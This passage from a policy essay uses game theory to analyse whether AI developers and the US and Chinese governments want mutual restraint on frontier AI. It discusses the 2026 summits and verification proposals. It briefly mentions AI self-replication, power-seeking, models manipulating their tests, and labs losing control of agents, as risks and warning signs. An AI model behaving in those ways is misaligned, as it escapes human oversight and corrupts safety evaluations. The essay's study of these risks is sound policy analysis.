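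OpenAI's position is less clear. Altman said in September that the industry could not push much further on capabilities without more progress on understanding and controlling its models, which is a stronger statement than Amodei's. By October, however, people outside OpenAI were using GPT-6 Astra, despite the company's concern about its cyber capability. OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had also signed an open letter in July defending open-source AI. Its promise to match Anthropic's evaluators suggests that it will reciprocate when it has little to lose. Anthropic's delay, which lasts until at least January, could show whether OpenAI will also reciprocate when it has more to lose. A comparable delay by OpenAI would be the first good evidence that it is in a stag hunt over pacing.

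The posts of 12 September are almost the only evidence of what Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI want. Hassabis endorsed a direction but left the details open. He chairs Google DeepMind but does not control its parent company, Alphabet. Musk's three words included no conditions, so nobody could say what would count as keeping or breaking them. On this evidence, either company could be in any of the three games.

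Meta signed the White House agreement but was not among the four developers that backed pacing in September. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke at the White House of several layers of auditing and controls and of the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. A company could want these safeguards and public confidence while still preferring to race rather than join in coordinated restraint.

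Nvidia and Microsoft led the July letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. Their interests differ from Anthropic's, though the letter doesn't mean they oppose every slowdown at the frontier. Nvidia sells the chips that developers race with, so it could easily prefer a joint race to joint restraint. Makers of open models would also be awkward partners in an agreement, because once they publish a model's weights, others can keep improving it whatever the makers have promised.

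Some of these companies could slow down even if the others didn't join. Amodei's limit applies to any capable outsider, so a group of leaders can slow down by only about as much time as its lead over the nearest one. If that outsider is four months behind, the leaders can slow down for a while but cannot gain the year or two that Amodei thinks would matter most.

The Chinese developers are the outsiders he worries about. Berkowitz found in September that nobody in China was changing their mind the way the American executives were. That is weak evidence about what Chinese companies prefer, since they had received no offer to match, and a company that is behind has less reason than a leader to volunteer restraint. Its silence could reflect distrust, a wish to catch up, or an expectation that the government will decide.

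## Do the United States and China want mutual restraint?

Neither government has publicly offered to limit AI development if the other does the same. This could mean deadlock, where at least one side prefers the race, or a stag hunt in which each side is waiting for the other to make the first offer. Treating each government as a single player is also a simplification. In the United States, for example, the president, federal agencies, Congress and voters may rank the outcomes differently.

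### The United States

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. That month, as Babic and Wong recall, President Trump declared that America had started the AI race and would win it. *Winning the Race* describes what the country would gain by leading, but it doesn't consider an outcome in which both countries hold back. Nicholson's 1903 railway memorandum had the same omission. To address some of the dangers of AI, the plan calls for more research on how to understand and control AI systems, and for government tests of frontier models for national security risks. It also proposes exploring chips that report their own location, so that officials can keep them away from rivals. Inspectors could use the same feature to verify a treaty.

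Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September 2026, twelve days after the heads of four American developers endorsed a slower pace. That day he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) treats the post as a sign that he still opposed guardrails, and says he argued for unfettered development to preserve America's edge. Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026) reports that he named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail, which suggests he would prosecute misuse but let developers build what they like. When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

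Trump objected to the limits themselves, which looks more like deadlock than distrust. If he had wanted mutual restraint but distrusted China, he would have had a reason to say what evidence he needed. But he was about to negotiate, and a leader who wanted a deal might not want to seem eager for one.

His officials have taken a similar position abroad. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* contrasts this with China's support for multilateral oversight, and adds that the two countries' positions were reversed two years earlier. American policy can evidently change with an election, so China has reason to doubt that an agreement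 with one president would last under the next.

The second Trump administration rolled back much of the government's work on AI governance but kept a narrower programme on cybersecurity and alignment, according to Werbach in Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. Officials accept that failures in those areas could be catastrophic and threaten national security. So the American government still employs people to study the dangers that would justify restraint, even though the president doesn't want to slow down.

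Export controls are harder to interpret, because the administration has both loosened and tightened them. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 processors to China if it paid a 25 per cent fee, and critics including Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of selling out national security. Eleven months later, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting. A government that expected the first superintelligence to give its owner power over everyone else would be unlikely to sell its rival the chips to build one. The H200 decision suggests that Trump values winning outright (W) less than his speeches imply. A smaller W makes a stag hunt more likely, but only for someone who also thinks the danger is substantial.

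By slowing China, the controls also raise America's chance of winning if both countries race. This makes racing together more attractive to the United States and less attractive to China. The controls could therefore make China more interested in an agreement, but they also give it reason to think America's real aim is to win.

Trump will face a less friendly Congress from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses after winning them in the November midterm elections. The newsletter Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Candidates campaigned mostly on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, so the result is poor evidence of how the new members would vote on a pact with China. Congress can't negotiate with Xi, but it could pass a law that slowed American developers whatever China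 did, or one that took effect only once the president certified that China was slowing too. The second law would work as a reciprocal pledge, but a reluctant president could easily keep it from taking effect by not certifying.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a poll in which 53 per cent of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday "destroy humanity". Somebody who believes this might want a mutual pause, or might want the United States to win because they think AI would be even more dangerous in China's hands. To tell the two apart, a pollster would have to ask people whether they prefer a verified pause by both countries to an American lead, and whether they prefer it to a race.

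### China

China's legislature doesn't make policy independently of the Communist Party, so the evidence about Chinese preferences comes mainly from Xi, official documents and state spending.

At the White House in September, Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control". He repeated the idea in Shenzhen, where he called on both countries to increase contacts and coordination, prevent risks from AI and make sure that humans always control it, according to *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a Russian-language report by the state news agency Xinhua.

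Chinese officials were writing about loss of control well before the two presidents discussed it, so Xi's wording was not a new response to the alarm in Silicon Valley. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control. In September 2024, a national standards committee went further in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists the possibility that future AI will acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize power from people.

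But a government can want control without wanting to go slower. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, but he also called for China to become self-reliant in advanced chips and basic software. The state backed the second goal in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for the third phase of its national semiconductor fund. Under a 2017 plan, China aims to become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. "Human control" can also mean the Party's control over what chatbots tell people, which has little to do with superintelligence.

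China's proposals for international governance are similarly ambiguous. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for AI cooperation, and a year later, at a conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). These initiatives would give China influence and give poorer countries access to AI, but they set no limit on how capable a model may become. A country that is behind also has a selfish reason to favour international oversight, since rules on the most advanced models would bind the leader first.

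People in China seem less worried about AI than Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Xi is therefore under less public pressure to slow down than an American president, though he would also find it easier to impose a slowdown.

Specialists have mostly concluded that the leadership takes the danger seriously enough to talk about it but not enough to slow down. In September, *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026) judged that neither country was ready to slow down, although the two countries had plenty to discuss. A Chinese commentary on the leaders' May summit (Fudan University, 2026) calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

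Chinese state media and commentators have been more suspicious. Asia Times reports that before the September summit, they attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They also expected America to tighten its controls and so push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If Chinese officials share this view, they would probably see an American offer to pause as an attempt to stop the race while America was still ahead. Aumann's objection applies here too, because an American government that wanted to win would also like China to stop. Chinese self-sufficiency would also weaken one of the better verification methods, tracking new chips, which is easiest while a few foreign companies supply the equipment and parts.

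### What the summits produced

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In Beijing, they discussed regulating AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which described the talks planned for September as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under Trump's administration. But CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's written account of the May meeting explicitly mentioned their growing competition over technology.

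Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of the Washington summit. Under the seventh, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November. The list contains no limit on AI development. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

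The American account was similar. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the incident channel and the work on military crises, and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The White House added that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Mills, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the meeting had brought "no specific new AI developments".

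The Shenzhen talks on 19 November produced more striking language but less in writing. BigGo Finance reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between them, but it presents the sentences about AI as Xi's remarks, not as something the two sides agreed.

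The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) notes that they agreed to this while still competing for supremacy in AI. Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

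| Item | Where it is recorded | What it covers | Does it limit development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dialogue (September) | Xinhua's list of results | An exchange of views on risks and benefits | No |
| AI incident channel (September) | Announcements by both governments | Accidents and other incidents | No |
| Military crisis memorandum (September) | Announcements by both governments; still to be concluded | Crises between the armed forces | No |
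| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | News reports of the talks | Unspecified | Unknown |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | Bessent's interview | Military use | No |

Both countries could carry out every specified item in the table and still build more capable models as fast as they can. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" (Faisal 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*).

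The incident channel may still be the most useful item for restraint, because it could bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a group of AI agents and told the Americans how it happened, both governments would have the same evidence. But each would have to admit its own failures, and a frank report might reveal how advanced the model was. The governments are more likely to use the channel when an accident has already crossed a border.

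The understanding on military decisions requires less of the two countries than it seems to, because Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and few generals want to give those decisions up. Still, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear forces may be easier to reach than other agreements on AI or on nuclear weapons. The rest of the report is discouraging for anyone who hopes to copy Cold War arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, partly because of American concern about China's nuclear build-up. Nuclear-armed states have responded to the growing risks by investing in deterrence. A treaty on superintelligence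 would be much more complicated than New START and would need the agreement of governments that let New START lapse.

### The case that both should want restraint

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. But even in a stag hunt, racing is just as rational for a state that expects the other to race, so the argument also requires that each state can see what the other is doing. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that others can verify and independently audit. Harack and colleagues estimate that states would need five years of serious work before they could verify rules about data centres, which is the main reason to doubt that governments can do this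 yet.

*The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, shares some authors with *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* but makes a more cautious claim. It argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interests under specific conditions, and treats whether those conditions hold today as a separate question. That distinction seems right, because a model can show which beliefs would make restraint attractive to a self-interested state, but not whether Xi and Trump hold them.

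Babic and Wong also see a stag hunt, but for a different reason. They argue that countries in a real race compete for something only one of them can have, whereas many people can use an AI model at once, as anybody can with the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek releases openly. This is a good point about the commercial benefits of AI, but it applies less well to military dominance, which two rivals can't share. Most of the gains they describe, such as trade and avoiding dangerous mistakes, also don't require anyone to slow down. The two governments may already be cooperating for these gains, since an incident channel and a crisis memorandum both fit Babic and Wong's argument. The success of these measures wouldn't show that either government wanted a pause.

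Wagman (2026) comes closer to a plan for restraint in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. She used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. She doesn't expect the two countries to agree on censorship, surveillance or military uses of AI, and thinks they don't need to. Neither country gains from losing control of a system that can copy itself, build its own successors or help someone make a biological weapon.

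Wagman proposes that the two governments negotiate when to slow AI development rather than how fast it should go. They would choose early warning signs in advance, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating their tests, or an unusual jump in computing. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or stop. This is an if-then commitment with the same trigger for both sides, so even a sceptical president could sign it.

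Some of the warning signs would be hard to measure, as the dispute over Anthropic's automated-research threshold showed. A foreign inspector would see a jump in computing much more easily.

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and wants cheating to be detectable and penalized heavily enough that each country does better by complying. Such penalties would make the pact useful even in a prisoner's dilemma, so the two governments could sign without knowing which game they were in. But the pact would still need to provide assurance. In her view, neither country can sensibly hold back without good reason to believe that its rival is held back too, and this confidence would have to come from inspections and penalties instead of goodwill.

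### The case that they will race anyway

Many analysts think a slowdown is unrealistic. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the two countries can still make the race safer, because the United States can benefit from AI safety in China without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing its own development. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) is slightly more hopeful, and its full title adds "Don't count them out either." These forecasts of what governments will do could be correct in any of the three games, including a stag hunt in which neither side believes the other.

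People who want the United States to race think a lead is worth the risk, because they expect the loser to be dominated at best and destroyed in a one-sided war at worst. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is. Cooperation could let both powers obtain transformative AI at about the same time, which would preserve the balance between them. In a close race each side has about as much to lose as to gain, which supports the article's conclusion. But in Gan's model, closely matched rivals have less time to respond to a breakout. They may therefore find a truce harder to keep, even if they find it more attractive.

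A commentary in China-US Focus calls the problem a prisoner's dilemma and blames the United States for moving from "hitting the brakes" to "stepping on the gas". But that change of policy can't establish that the problem is a prisoner's dilemma, because a country would also accelerate in deadlock, or in a stag hunt if it had lost confidence in its rival.

Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. American critics of a pause have the opposite worry, that China would use it to catch up. A deal that reassured one country on this point would therefore alarm the other.

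### Ahead and behind

An example shows how much depends on the terms. As before, winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1 and catastrophe is worth −9. Suppose the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning whether both countries race or both pace. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, falling to 5 per cent only if both pace. If just one country races, its chance of winning rises from 80 to 95 per cent if it is the leader, and from 20 to 50 per cent if it is the follower.

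| | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.12 | −0.09 | −0.36 | −0.90 | Stag hunt |
| Follower | −1.02 | −0.90 | −1.44 | −1.71 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The follower gains more by cheating because it has more ground to make up, while the leader loses more if the other side cheats. Inspectors could persuade the leader to hold back, but the follower would race even if it were certain that the leader was doing so.

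Now suppose the follower catches up during the slowdown, by learning from published research or stealing secrets, and the odds become even. R is then −0.45 for both countries. The follower would rather pace than cheat, so its game becomes a stag hunt. But the leader gets −0.36 if both race, which is more than R, so its game is a deadlock. The American fear that China would use a pause to catch up is reasonable on these numbers.

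The two countries can both be in a stag hunt only if the deal raises the follower's chance of winning from 20 per cent to between about 26 and 31 per cent. The United States might do this by selling China more chips, though negotiators could hardly aim for so narrow a range. Goldstein and Salib's threat to throttle trade would instead lower T, the follower's payoff from racing while the leader paces. If it lowered T by more than 0.12, pacing would become the follower's best reply to a pacing leader. But trade threats are awkward at the moment, because the two governments agreed in Shenzhen to extend a trade truce that was due to expire in January.

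Mutual restraint is easier when racing is more dangerous. If racing carries a 20 per cent risk and pacing still halves it, both countries are in a stag hunt at the original 80–20 odds, and each needs only 40 per cent confidence that the other will pace too. The game is still a stag hunt if the follower catches up completely.

Whether Goldstein and Salib are right about second place also depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose pacing made the leader certain to win. At a 5 per cent risk from racing, the follower would get −1.20 from that deal and −1.02 from the race, so it would refuse the deal. At 20 per cent, it would get −1.80 from the deal and −2.28 from the race, so it would do better to accept, even if the deal were humiliating. China's answer to a pacing deal may therefore depend as much on its leaders' beliefs about loss of control as on their pride.

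Each country's view of its own position also matters. Amodei thinks American companies are 6 to 12 months ahead, while the Chinese commentators in Asia Times think Washington is afraid of losing. If each government believed it was ahead or soon would be, each would demand terms that suit a leader.

### What nobody has asked them

The Trump administration's conduct fits deadlock over limits on development better than the other games. That judgment covers only one administration, and the president only recently became interested in superintelligence and in guardrails, however vague. China's government could be playing any of the three games. It has talked about loss of control for longer and more consistently than the White House has, but because China is behind, it gives up less by praising limits, and it is spending heavily to catch up.

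The most important unknown is how likely each leadership thinks a catastrophe is. The published results of the summits contain no estimate, and a government could endorse "human control" with almost any estimate in mind. It is also unclear whether either government would still hold back if it could race ahead safely, since neither has knowingly been in that position.

A specific offer would produce better evidence of whether the two governments want mutual restraint than another speech would. The United States could propose that each country declare its largest data centres and let inspectors count the chips, with neither having to act until both had agreed. A government in deadlock would have little reason to accept except to gather intelligence, and would probably haggle over the details until the proposal failed. A government in a stag hunt would have a reason to accept, but the experience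 of Iraq suggests that it might still refuse for fear of what else the inspectors would see. The two governments could make such an offer through the AI Dialogue without first agreeing to slow down.
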